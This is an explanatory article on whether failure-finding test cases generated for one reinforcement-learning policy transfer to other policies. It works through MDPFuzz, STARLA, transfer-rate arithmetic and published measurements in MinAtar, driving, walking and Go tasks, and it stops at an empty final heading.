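# Reusing test cases across reinforcement-learning policies

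## Policies, test cases and failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward or penalty for its actions, and training adjusts it so that later actions earn more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots and self-driving cars. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, which is hard to interpret, and the agent could meet far too many situations to test one by one. Anyone who wants to rely on a policy therefore has to search for the situations in which it fails.

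Testers mostly look for a policy's failures by automated search. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, describe search-based testing as the use of optimisation to generate test cases that are likely to uncover faults. The search runs the *policy under test*, the one whose failures the tester wants to find, and favours situations that make it fail. It is not obvious how useful the resulting test cases are for testing a different policy for the same task, or a later version of the same policy.

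### One game, step by step

*MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019), a set of miniature Atari games for research, shrinks Breakout to a ten-by-ten grid. Three rows of bricks lie along the top, a paddle slides along the bottom, and a ball travels diagonally between them. The ball bounces off walls and bricks, and it leaves the paddle to the left or right depending on which side it hit. Each broken brick earns one point. When the last brick is broken, three new rows appear. The game ends when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen.

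The *environment* is the game and its rules. Its *state* is everything that affects what can happen next: where the ball and the paddle are, which bricks remain, and which way the ball is moving. An *action* is what the agent can do at one step: move the paddle left, move it right, or leave it alone. The *reward* is one point for each brick and zero otherwise. An *episode* is one game from first state to last, and its *return* is the total reward over the episode. In many environments the agent receives only part of the state, called its *observation*. Breakout is the only one of the five MinAtar games in which the agent receives the full state.

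Most simulators offer these pieces through the same two commands. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard interface, in which "reset" puts the environment into an initial state and begins an episode, and "step" carries out one action and returns the next observation and the reward. It also separates two ways for an episode to end. Termination depends on the state, as when the ball gets past the paddle, while truncation only means that a time limit has run out. A tester who confuses the two will count a policy that was still playing well at the time limit as one that lost the ball.

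### How one project comes to have many policies

Training starts from random network weights, and the agent explores by trying random actions. The computer generates these random values from a number called the *seed*. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) isolated the seed's effect on training a simulated drone to hover. They saved a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 50,000 steps of a 500,000-step run, so each run produced ten policies. Five runs with the same seed produced networks with identical parameters at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds, and everything else held fixed, produced no identical checkpoints, and their final returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

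Tuning multiplies the number of policies again. Hyperparameters are settings of the training procedure, such as how much the network changes after each batch of experience. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends at least five seeds for tuning, with separate seeds for the final test. A team that compares ten settings on five seeds has fifty policies before the final test begins. So many runs are justified because *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already traced differences in results to seeds, hyperparameters and even the choice of codebase, and urged researchers to run many trials.

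In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, the study closest to the question of shared tests, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred policies for each of four MinAtar games, using one published training script. All the policies were strong players, but their average returns in Breakout ranged from about 350 to about 750.

Test results can also change between successive versions of a single policy. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the training log of an agent that learns to park a car among other vehicles. The log records whether the policy, as it was at that point in training, passed or failed each situation. They reran 4,547 of these situations with the finished policy. It did better overall, passing 71 situations recorded as failures, but it failed 20 recorded as passes.

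### What an average score leaves out

Researchers usually compare policies by average return over many episodes, but the average can hide differences in consistency. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives the example of two breakfast robots. The first cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the second cooks a decent breakfast every day. The two can have the same expected return, even though most households would prefer one to the other. Flageat and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for spread from the average and letting the user choose the penalty's weight.

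The same problem occurs with real policies. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained policies for five full-size Atari games on ten seeds each and had every trained policy play a hundred games. In Breakout, the mean score was 209.3, with a standard error of only 3.2, but individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. For one training algorithm on Q*bert, the scores formed two clusters, and the mean fell between them, where scores were rare.

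A penalty for spread solves only part of this. Two robots may each burn the eggs 15% of the time, one when the pan is too hot and the other when the eggs are small, and no summary of returns will distinguish them. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) report in *Moments Matter* that agents often reach the same return but behave very differently, and that a slight change in a policy's parameters can change its behaviour disproportionately. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) note in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that even optimal policies for the same objective typically visit different states or take different actions.

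Gross, Betten and Spieker looked for the rarer case. They trained networks to imitate one expert and selected those that chose the same action in every state they could reach but relied on different features of the input. Such policies pass and fail together when they start from an ordinary state. But a combination of them could be more robust than a single member once the environment changed, so their actions must sometimes have differed there. This matters for testing because a test may well start from a state that ordinary play seldom reaches.

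### Test cases and oracles

To find out where two policies differ, a tester has to put both in the same situation. Giving them the same starting state is not always enough. Gross and colleagues point out that when the environment itself is random, the same policy may succeed on one run and fail on the next. MinAtar includes such randomness by design. In Seaquest, a submarine game, enemies emerge at random places, and the standard version of the MinAtar games sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of taking the new one.

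Betten and colleagues deal with this by defining a test case as a pair,

x = (s₀, key),

where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes every random event that follows. This works because a computer's random numbers come out of a calculation, and the same key always yields the same numbers. Ponse, Plaat and Moerland (2026), in *Jaxnasium*, present a software library in which the programmer hands a key to the environment openly, at reset and again at each step; one initial key suffices, since the program can derive the later ones from it. The policy must be predictable too. Many policies output probabilities over actions, and Betten and colleagues have them always take the likeliest one.

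Some simulator setups don't repeat a run exactly, even from the same starting state. Haridevan and colleagues ran one task a hundred times from identical starting states in the robot simulator Gazebo. When their program advanced the simulator directly, the hundred trajectories coincided. But when the actions were sent through ROS 2, a common messaging system for robots, they arrived with varying delays and the trajectories drifted apart. A tester using such a setup can fix little besides the starting state, and needs several runs per case to estimate how often the policy fails. Even where fixing the key makes a run repeatable, the verdict holds only for that key, and the same policy might have passed with another.

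Running policy π from test case x gives a record of the states, actions and rewards that follow, written exec(x, π). The *test oracle* is the rule that judges this record:

O(x, π) = 1 if the run is a failure, and 0 if it is a pass.

The number 1 stands for the bad outcome, so adding up a policy's results counts its failures.

The tester decides what counts as a failure. Gross and colleagues, in *Gimitest*, imagine a spaceship that starts high above a planet with limited fuel, and an oracle that checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. In the parking task of Xu and colleagues, a run fails if the car hits something or does not park. Betten and colleagues use a much narrower rule, under which a policy fails if the episode terminates within the first ten steps. In Breakout, that means the ball gets past the paddle almost at once. A policy that loses the ball on the eleventh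 step passes, and so does one that keeps the ball in play without breaking a brick. The rule suits tests that begin in a crisis, and the resulting failure rates measure only how often policies fail early.

### When one policy's failures are another's

Suppose a project has five policies, P1 to P5, and six test cases, a to f. In the invented results below, a 1 marks a failure.

| Test case | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
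|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P2 and P3 each fail three of the six tests, so they would tie in a ranking by pass rate. Both fail b and c, but only P2 fails e and only P3 fails f.

Now let P1 be the policy under test. A search that ran P1 and kept its failures would return a, b, c and e. These are *tailored test cases*, since the behaviour of one policy guided the search that found them. The *transfer rate* measures how far they apply elsewhere. From P1 to a single other policy, say P2, it is

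(number of test cases that both P1 and P2 fail) ÷ (number of test cases that P1 fails).

P2 fails three of the four test cases that P1 fails, a transfer rate of 3/4. P3 and P4 fail two each, a rate of 1/2, and P5 fails one, a rate of 1/4. When there are several other policies, the transfer rate is the average over them. Here it is 1/2, since eight of the sixteen runs fail.

The transfer rate of one half can mislead. None of the other four policies fails a, but all four fail c, and a test that every policy fails may be impossible to pass with any sequence of actions. An example is a Breakout position in which the ball is about to land at the far end from the paddle. If the tester drops c on that suspicion, three tests and twelve runs remain, four of those runs fail, and the transfer rate falls to one third. A reported transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester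 handled cases like c.

The rate also depends on the direction. P5 fails only c and f, and P1 fails one of those two, so the rate from P5 to P1 is 1/2, while the rate from P1 to P5 is 1/4. Averaged over the other four policies, P5's failures transfer at a rate of 3/4, as do P3's and P4's. The failures of P5, the best policy in the table, therefore transfer more often than P1's, but this could easily be luck because P5 has only two failures and one of them, c, is doubtful.

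A transfer rate counts only the tests that the first policy failed, so it excludes f, which P1 passes and P3, P4 and P5 all fail. A tester who kept only the four tests that P1 failed and later ran P5 on them would record one failure, on c, which may not be P5's fault. The tester would miss the weakness that P5 shares with P3 and P4.

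## How test generators fit their cases to one policy

In the invented example, the tester ran P1 and kept the cases it failed. Most published generators also run the policy under test to decide which situations look promising, then try more situations of the same kind. The policy therefore affects which cases enter the suite even before anyone records a failure.

### MDPFuzz, step by step

Fuzzing finds bugs in software by feeding a program a stream of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapted it to trained policies. MDP stands for Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. MDPFuzz needs no access to the policy's network, only to the states the policy passes through and the reward it collects. Its inputs are starting states, such as the positions and angles of a hundred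 vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA.

1. Draw starting states at random to form a pool, the *corpus*. Run the policy from each one and record its total reward, its sensitivity and the freshness of the run (both defined below).
2. Pick a state from the corpus, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Mutate the state, which means changing it slightly at random, for example by nudging the vehicles. Check that the result is still a legitimate starting state.
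4. Run the policy from the mutated state for a fixed number of steps.
5. If the run is a failure, store the mutated state among the results.
6. If the run is a pass, add the mutated state to the corpus when the policy earned less reward than it did from the original state, or when the run was fresh. Otherwise discard it.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until time runs out, which took twelve hours in the original experiments. Failing states go into the results and not back into the corpus. The search therefore approaches failures through states from which the policy still passed but did worse than before.

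To measure sensitivity, MDPFuzz adds a small random disturbance ΔS to a starting state S₀, runs the policy from both versions and compares the total rewards r and r′:

sensitivity(S₀) = |r − r′| ÷ ‖ΔS‖,

where ‖ΔS‖ is the size of the disturbance. Suppose that a disturbance of size 0.5 cuts the reward from 80 to 60. The sensitivity is 40. If an equal disturbance to another state cuts the reward only from 80 to 79, the sensitivity there is 2, and the search will pick the first state twenty times as often. Pang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the policy is fragile around that state.

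Freshness plays the part that code coverage plays in ordinary fuzzing, where the fuzzer keeps an input if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach. A policy's run is fresh if it looks unlike the runs before it. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, MDPFuzz computes the density

p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) ÷ p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) ÷ p(s₁)] × …

Each bracket estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. The whole product therefore needs only estimates of how common each state is in past runs and how common each pair of successive states is. Each estimate comes from a Gaussian mixture model, which adds up several bell-shaped curves to approximate the distribution of the data. A run whose density falls below a threshold counts as fresh, and the method then updates both models so that similar runs will have a higher density in future. The method uses these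 models for speed. In the driving task, comparing a new run with 1,000 stored runs one at a time took 54 seconds, while the mixture models took a quarter of a second regardless of the number of earlier runs.

Pang and colleagues tested five systems, including two driving policies, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a walking robot. Twelve hours of fuzzing found, on average, between 81 and 162 failures in each system. For one of the driving policies, two hours of random sampling beforehand had found a single crash. They also reported that the search found far fewer failures without the freshness measure.

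### The replication

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion about freshness. They started from the original code and found several errors in it. In a game for cooperating agents, the program stored each starting state as a reference to an object that kept changing during the run, so the corpus filled up with final states. In the walking task, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. The original comparison depended on a version without freshness, but the code included that version for only one task, where it still computed the densities without using them. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the simpler fuzzer spent time on this unused calculation throughout the original comparison.

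Once they had repaired the code, the fuzzer without freshness found more failures in three of the four tasks, all but CARLA. Some of that advantage came from speed, since a fuzzer that skips the density calculation can run more tests in the same time. Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and ran each for 5,000 tests on seven tasks, however long they took, so speed no longer mattered. The fuzzer without freshness found at least as many failures as the other on all seven, including 33% more in CARLA, where it had previously found fewer, and 175% more in the aircraft task. None of the mixture-model settings they tried changed the overall result. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks and tied with it on the seventh.

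This is good evidence that the freshness measure doesn't help find more failures. The evidence about the variety of those failures is weaker, because the study examined it only with two-dimensional plots. In four of the seven tasks, the plots showed no clear difference between the methods.

Later tools have mostly dropped the mixture models. Gross and colleagues left them out of the version of MDPFuzz in *Gimitest*. The CureFuzz method, from *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), replaces them with a faster novelty score, which cut the analysis time per test in CARLA from 0.855 to 0.008 seconds. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Kang, You and colleagues ran five fuzzers and random testing for twelve hours each on three tasks, and the updated MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task. On the walking robot it found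 11,945, against 8,026 for random testing. But its failures were repetitive. In CARLA they fell into only two clusters of behaviour, while random testing found fewer failures but in about six clusters. This repetition is a problem for reusing a suite, because hundreds of nearly identical cases may test for only one mistake, made by one policy.

### STARLA

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and carries the best into the next generation. Each candidate is a whole episode, stored as a list of states and actions. STARLA creates the first population by running the policy under test from random starting states.

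Three scores guide the search. The first favours episodes in which the policy earned little reward. The second favours episodes with high uncertainty, in which the policy gave its chosen action only a slightly higher probability than the runner-up. The third is the probability of failure predicted by a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on the policy's training episodes and its random runs.

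STARLA groups together states that the policy treats alike, and gives the random forest a list of the groups that each episode visited. The policies it tests estimate the future reward of each action, called the action's *Q-value*, and two states belong to the same group if, for every action, their Q-values fall into the same bracket. In Cart-Pole, where a policy moves a cart to balance a pole, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups. From these lists alone, the random forest predicted failures with 97% accuracy. A different policy would have different Q-values, and so different groups.

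STARLA combines two episodes by cutting each one at a state from the same group and swapping the parts that follow. This requires no simulation, but the policy might never produce the resulting episodes, so the last stage replays each promising one. Where the policy chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA gives it the recorded state instead of the simulated one, and discards the episode if the policy still chooses a different action.

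Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing, allowing both the same number of executed episodes. STARLA found 2,861 failing episodes in Cart-Pole, while random testing found 2,291. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, STARLA found 657 and random testing found 591. These gains are real but modest for a method that relies so heavily on one policy. Little of a STARLA episode carries over to another policy, because the new policy may depart from the recorded actions at the first step, and then only the starting state can be reused.

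### Where the tested policy enters

| Stage | MDPFuzz | STARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Random starting states, ranked by how sensitive the policy is to changes in them | Episodes from the policy's own runs |
| Fitness | The policy's reward and, in the original version, the freshness of its runs | The policy's reward and its certainty |
| Learned predictors | Mixture models of the policy's past runs, in the original version only | A random forest trained on the policy's episodes, with states grouped by its Q-values |
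| Confirmation | The policy's run is a failure | The policy repeats the recorded actions and fails |

Removing the freshness measure from MDPFuzz eliminates only one of these influences. Other generators rely on the tested policy in similar ways. The surrogate-guided searches that Xu and colleagues study start from failures in the policy's training log. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) looks for varied failures by keeping the lowest-reward test case for each kind of behaviour, but both the reward and the behaviour are those of the policy under test. A suite could therefore be varied by this measure and still cover only the ways one policy fails.

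Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy passes the same test case, which shows that the case can be passed. This check also discards every failure that the two policies share, and those are the failures most likely to recur in a third policy.

### Why tailoring should limit reuse

Test cases tailored to one policy may still be useful for others. The argument that their reuse is limited has three premises, and the third is the most open to doubt.

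Whether a policy fails a test case depends partly on the situation and partly on the policy. In Breakout, a ball that is about to land several squares from the paddle is hard for any policy to return. A policy may also miss an easy ball if that angle was rare in its training. The policy tends to matter more in longer runs, because small differences in action lead to different later states. If two policies place the paddle one square apart, the ball may bounce left for one and right for the other. When one of them loses the ball forty steps later, the starting state may have had little to do with it.

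Small differences in actions matter less in some tasks. Pang and colleagues took a driving policy and forced its steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames of a 100-frame run. Changing a single frame caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and changing half the frames caused a collision in only 11.5% of runs. A policy that keeps steering back into its lane soon undoes a small difference, so two good driving policies may stay close together and fail in the same places. Test length also matters, because runs have less time to drift apart under the ten-step rule of Betten and colleagues.

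The second premise is that a search favours cases in which the situation is hard and the tested policy also handles it badly. Keeping only the failures produces this effect, even if the tester finds them at random. Guiding the search can strengthen it. MDPFuzz moves towards states in which the tested policy earns less reward, without distinguishing hard situations from quirks of the policy. But if hard situations are easier to reach by mutation, a guided search may collect more of them than random testing would. So the argument doesn't imply that a fuzzer's failures transfer worse than failures found at random.

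The third premise is that only the part of a failure caused by the situation carries over to other policies. A second policy faces the same hard situation but has its own weaknesses. If so, cases tailored to one policy should make other policies fail more often than random states do, but much less often than they make the original policy fail.

### Ten thousand states

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a task has 10,000 possible starting states, 100 of them hard. Every policy fails on each hard state with probability 0.9. Each policy also fails on a different random 3% of the other 9,900 states.

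P1 fails about 90 of the hard states and 297 of the others, or 387 in all. A second policy, P2, fails about 81 of those 90 and 9 of those 297, so 90 of P1's 387 failures transfer, a rate of 23%. P2 fails only about 4% of all states, so it is about six times as likely to fail a state that P1 fails as one drawn at random, though it still passes more than three-quarters of the states P1 fails.

A third policy fails about 81% of the roughly 90 states that P1 and P2 both fail, so one extra policy is enough to remove nearly all the accidental failures.

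| States | Number | Share that are hard | Share that a further policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1% | 4% |
| P1 fails | 387 | 23% | 23% |
| P1 and P2 both fail | 90 | 90% | 81% |
| P1 fails and P2 passes | 297 | 3% | 6% |

In the last row, the tester keeps only the cases that P1 fails and a second policy passes. These cases are barely harder for a third policy than random states. They would lose less of their difficulty if the second policy were very strong, because it would pass most of the hard states and the tester would keep them. Kang and colleagues chose second policies that failed at most 2.5% of random tests.

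The same calculation works for any mixture of hard and easy states. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly trained policy fails state x. If policies fail independently once the state is fixed, the expected transfer rate is

mean of θ² ÷ mean of θ = mean of θ + (variance of θ ÷ mean of θ).

The first term is the failure rate on random states. The second is the increase from using another policy's failures instead, and it comes entirely from differences in difficulty between states. If every state were equally hard, the variance would be zero, and P1's failures would be no better than random states for testing P2. In the example, the mean is 0.039 and the variance is 0.0075, which gives the 23% found above.

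The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied systems that run several versions of a program in case one fails, and asked how often the versions would fail together. Their key insight, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, was that a program's inputs vary in difficulty.

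### Shared training, shared weaknesses

The example assumes that, outside the 100 hard states, one policy's failures are independent of another's. That may not hold, because policies for the same task often come from the same training script. They learn from the same reward, use the same kind of network, and encounter similar states during training, so they may well develop the same weaknesses.

The failures in STARLA's Cart-Pole experiment would probably recur in other policies, even in situations that are not hard, because they stem from the reward. A failure here means that the cart runs off the end of its track. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that the standard reward does little to prevent this, and about a third of the policy's random runs failed. They tested only one Cart-Pole policy, but the same reward would do just as little to keep any other policy trained on it away from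 the edge.

Evidence from ordinary software is similar. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. According to Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version was run on a million tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for that problem. Policies from one script have even more in common than programs by 27 separate programmers. But the result doesn't show that shared habits caused the shared failures, because hard inputs alone would make failures coincide, as the 100 hard states do in the example.

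Shared habits could give every policy from one training script the same blind spot. If this blind spot is 100 further states that are not hard in themselves but that each of these policies fails with probability 0.9, and random failures are reduced so that P1 still fails 387 states in total, another policy from the same script now fails 43% of those 387 states. A policy from a different script, with its own blind spot elsewhere, still fails only 23% of them.

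So the objection is a good one for policies from the same script. Their failures may transfer much better than the simple example suggests, and tailoring tests to one of them does less harm. But it also weakens the remedy of looking for agreement between policies. There are about 166 states where two policies from the script with the blind spot both fail. A third policy from that script fails in 88% of these states, but a policy from the other script fails in only 45%. Agreement between policies with the same training therefore can't separate situations that are hard from situations that the training handles badly. The resulting test cases are tailored to the training script instead of to one policy, which may be acceptable if every future policy will come from that script. How much the failures of real policies overlap has to be measured.

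### Why one policy's failures make an unfair ranking

Suppose a team uses P1's 387 failures as a benchmark for all its policies. In the original example, every policy is equally good. But P1 fails 100% of the benchmark, because the benchmark contains only cases P1 failed, while the others fail about 23%.

A worse policy would also beat P1. Suppose a policy P6 fails the hard states as often as the other policies do, but fails 6% of the remaining states instead of 3%. It fails about 684 of the 10,000 states, nearly twice as many as P1. On the benchmark it fails about 99 of 387, or 26%, and ranks far above P1. A policy can tie with P1 on this benchmark but can't rank below it.

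The same mistake is easy to make when comparing old and new versions of a policy. If the team replaces P1 with an equally weak policy trained from another seed and reruns the 387 cases, 77% of the failures will disappear. The new policy has as many failures as P1, but about 297 of them are in states that P1 passed, which the benchmark doesn't include.

A fresh search after retraining avoids this mistake. Pang and colleagues retrained the aircraft system on failures that MDPFuzz had found, then fuzzed it again for twelve hours. The number of failures fell from 139 to 29. But a fresh search can make the new version look better than it is if the same kind of search supplied the training data. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot's policy on the results of Mazouni and colleagues' search for varied failures. Afterwards that search found 41.5% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 30.7%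 more, and the failure rate on 1,000 random configurations rose from 1.6% to 1.9%.

Leaving P1 out of the ranking helps, because the generator didn't use the remaining policies to choose the cases. The ranking is still unfair if some of those policies resemble P1 more than others do. In the version of the example with a blind spot, a policy from P1's script fails 43% of the benchmark and a policy from the other script fails 23%, although the two fail equally often over all 10,000 states.

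## How often failures recur in other policies

The 23% transfer rate in the invented example depended on how many hard states it contained. Measured rates range from a few per cent to 98%. Some were measured between a policy and a later version of it, some between policies from different training runs, and some between a policy and a system that other developers built.

### Later versions of one policy

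A later version of a policy has the same network, reward and past experience as the earlier one, so it should probably keep many of the same weaknesses. Xu and colleagues reran logged situations in two tasks besides parking, which provides a check on this. In one, a simulated humanoid has to stay upright for 300 steps. In the other, DonkeyCar, a simulated car steers by camera along a winding road.

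The paper gives the recorded failure rate but not how many of the rerun situations were recorded failures, so we have to estimate that number. For parking, 2.6% of the 4,547 rerun situations is about 118. The finished policy passed 71 of these, so about 60% of the recorded failures (71 ÷ 118) did not recur. The same calculation works for the other two tasks.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
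| Situations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Recorded failure rate | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Recorded failures (estimate) | 118 | 746 | 594 |
| Recorded failures that became passes | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Share of recorded failures that vanished | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Recorded passes that became failures | 20 | 406 | 291 |

Between 40% and 62% of the logged failures recurred, far more than chance would produce. In parking, the finished policy was about 90 times as likely to fail in a situation logged as a failure as in one logged as a pass. In the other two tasks, it was about ten times as likely. But a test suite made only from the logged failures would have missed many of the finished policy's failures. Among the rerun situations, about 30% of its failures in parking, 57% with the humanoid and 44% in DonkeyCar occurred in situations logged as passes.

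Some of these changes have nothing to do with learning. Each result comes from a single run, and Xu and colleagues warn that such results are noisy. If a policy fails in a situation half the time, then half the time a recorded failure won't recur, even if the policy hasn't changed. The agent also tries random actions during training, which may have caused some of the logged failures.

If run-to-run noise were the only cause, failures would become passes about as often as passes became failures. The humanoid results are close to that, with 439 changes one way and 406 the other, so noise could explain all of them. Noise alone can't explain the parking results, where failures became passes more than three times as often as the reverse. Running the finished policy twice on the same situations would show how much of the change is noise.

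The game of Go provides a longer record of successive versions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo does not defend until it is too late to save them. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo and not from good play.

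KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so Wang and colleagues could test attacks on older versions. They switched off search, the look-ahead that a Go program adds to its network's first choice. An attack that beat the latest network also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an earlier one. An attack developed against the earliest of the three did poorly against both later networks.

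In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started with the attack under way. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training against the corrected networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network, even though KataGo was now searching much more deeply. It still won by capturing a ring of stones.

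In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. With a little search, each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. The final adversary still won 42% of its games against the final version, which examined 65,536 positions per move. The adversaries' attacks used rings of stones that differed in ways people find trivial. Training on a fixed set of failures can therefore nearly stop those failures from recurring without fixing the underlying weakness.

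### Separate runs of one algorithm

Betten and colleagues provide the most direct measurement for separate training runs. They trained their MinAtar policies for 200 million steps each with the learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). For each game, they ranked the policies by average return and assigned them alternately to two groups so that both were about equally strong. They used the first group, the selection set, to help choose test cases. They used the second group, an evaluation set of 20 policies, only to run the finished suites.

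The single-policy baseline ran MDPFuzz on the best policy overall until it had found at least 20,000 failures. The 20 evaluation policies then ran a suite drawn from those failures. Because the best policy belonged to the selection set, the evaluation policies' average failure rate under the ten-step rule measures how often one policy's failures recur in others.

| Game | Transfer rate | Share of test cases confirmed solvable |
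|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | 74.3% |
| Breakout | 23.5% | 62.6% |
| Seaquest | 49.8% | 89.0% |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | 38.3% |

All the policies for a game came from one training script, yet the transfer rate in Breakout is less than a third of that in Space Invaders. The choice of test generator doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Betten and colleagues replaced MDPFuzz with a genetic algorithm that collected one policy's failures, the rates were about 25% in Breakout and 88% in Space Invaders.

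Test cases that no policy could pass would raise these rates. The last column gives the share of cases that at least one policy in the selection set passed, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are impossible. It is not entirely clear whether the transfer rates include these unconfirmed cases, but the Breakout figures suggest that they don't. In Breakout, 37% of the cases were not passed by any policy in the selection set. The evaluation policies were about as strong and would presumably have failed nearly all of those cases too, so including them would have put the transfer rate at 37% or more instead of 23.5%.

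If the rates leave out the unconfirmed cases, including them could raise the rate to 52% for Breakout and 95% for Space Invaders. If the rates already include them, the Space Invaders rate could be as low as 68% on confirmed cases alone. The Space Invaders rate would be high either way. A case counts as solvable even if only one policy passes it, so nearly every policy can still fail on a suite made up entirely of solvable cases.

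The ten-step limit probably raises the rates as well, since two policies have little time to diverge. In an extreme case, a separate experiment on Space Invaders, Betten and colleagues collected the 2,500 hardest cases they could find. The 20 evaluation policies together encountered only about two distinct observations per case, so most of those games must have ended almost at once. A longer limit would add slower failures, which depend more on each policy's own choices, but they didn't test one.

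It is also unclear how much of the transfer comes from using another policy's failures. Policies that average hundreds of points in Breakout can't often lose within ten steps of an ordinary start, so the failure rates are far above normal. But MDPFuzz alters its starting states, which may make them harder whether or not the first policy failed on them. There is no comparison with the 20 policies' failure rate on altered states chosen at random.

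### Different training algorithms

Earlier work on altered inputs compared policies from the same algorithm with policies from different ones. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies for four Atari games with three algorithms, using five random starts for each combination, and kept up to three of the best. They left the game itself alone and changed the image that the policy received at each step. For an image x, the change was

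η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is a penalty that grows as the policy gives less weight to the action it prefers. The formula shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction weakens that preference.

Huang and colleagues used one policy to compute changes to the game images, then applied them to another policy. Returns fell most when the changes came from the policy itself, less when they came from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when they came from a different algorithm. Even then, the loss was significant in most games. Changes that altered a few pixels a lot transferred between algorithms almost as well as they worked on the original policy. One such change in Pong drew a false ball below the real one, which could plausibly mislead any policy that had learned to follow the ball.

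Image changes that fool one policy may transfer more readily to another trained on the same experience. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained a second network on the same stored experience as the first. More than 70% of the changes they had made for the first also affected the second. All of this is indirect evidence about test cases, because a policy that is easy to fool with an altered image can still handle real situations well.

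Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, came closer to this question by reusing starting states. They took policies for simulated walking robots that other developers had trained with various algorithms. They picked states from a run in which the robot stayed safe and searched for small changes to those states that would make the same policy fail within a long run, typically by falling over. They then started the other policies from the changed states that had led to failure.

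How often failures recurred varied widely across robots and policies. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, 98% of the states in which the PPO policy failed also caused the A2C policy to fail, but only 13% of the A2C policy's failing states caused the PPO policy to fail. On Ant, a four-legged robot, one policy's failing states caused every other policy to fail more than 78% of the time. Failures on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, generally recurred less often in other policies.

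A difference in strength can produce this kind of asymmetry. The number of states that both policies fail is the same whichever policy comes first, so if both sets of failures come from the same pool of states,

(rate from P to Q) ÷ (rate from Q to P) = (number Q fails) ÷ (number P fails).

For the Hopper figures, the ratio is 98 ÷ 13, or about 7.5, so A2C would have to fail in about 7.5 times as many states as PPO. Under random changes of the same size, A2C failed only about three times as often as PPO (1.29% versus 0.41%).

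The rest may come from where the states were collected, because Xiong and colleagues looked for each policy's failures near its own runs. Two policies can make the same robot hop in different ways, so A2C may have struggled with states from the middle of PPO's hop even where PPO had no trouble. If so, the 98% partly measures how unfamiliar those states were to A2C. Starting A2C from states that PPO handled safely would test this, but the published ratios cover only failing states.

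### Go programs from different developers

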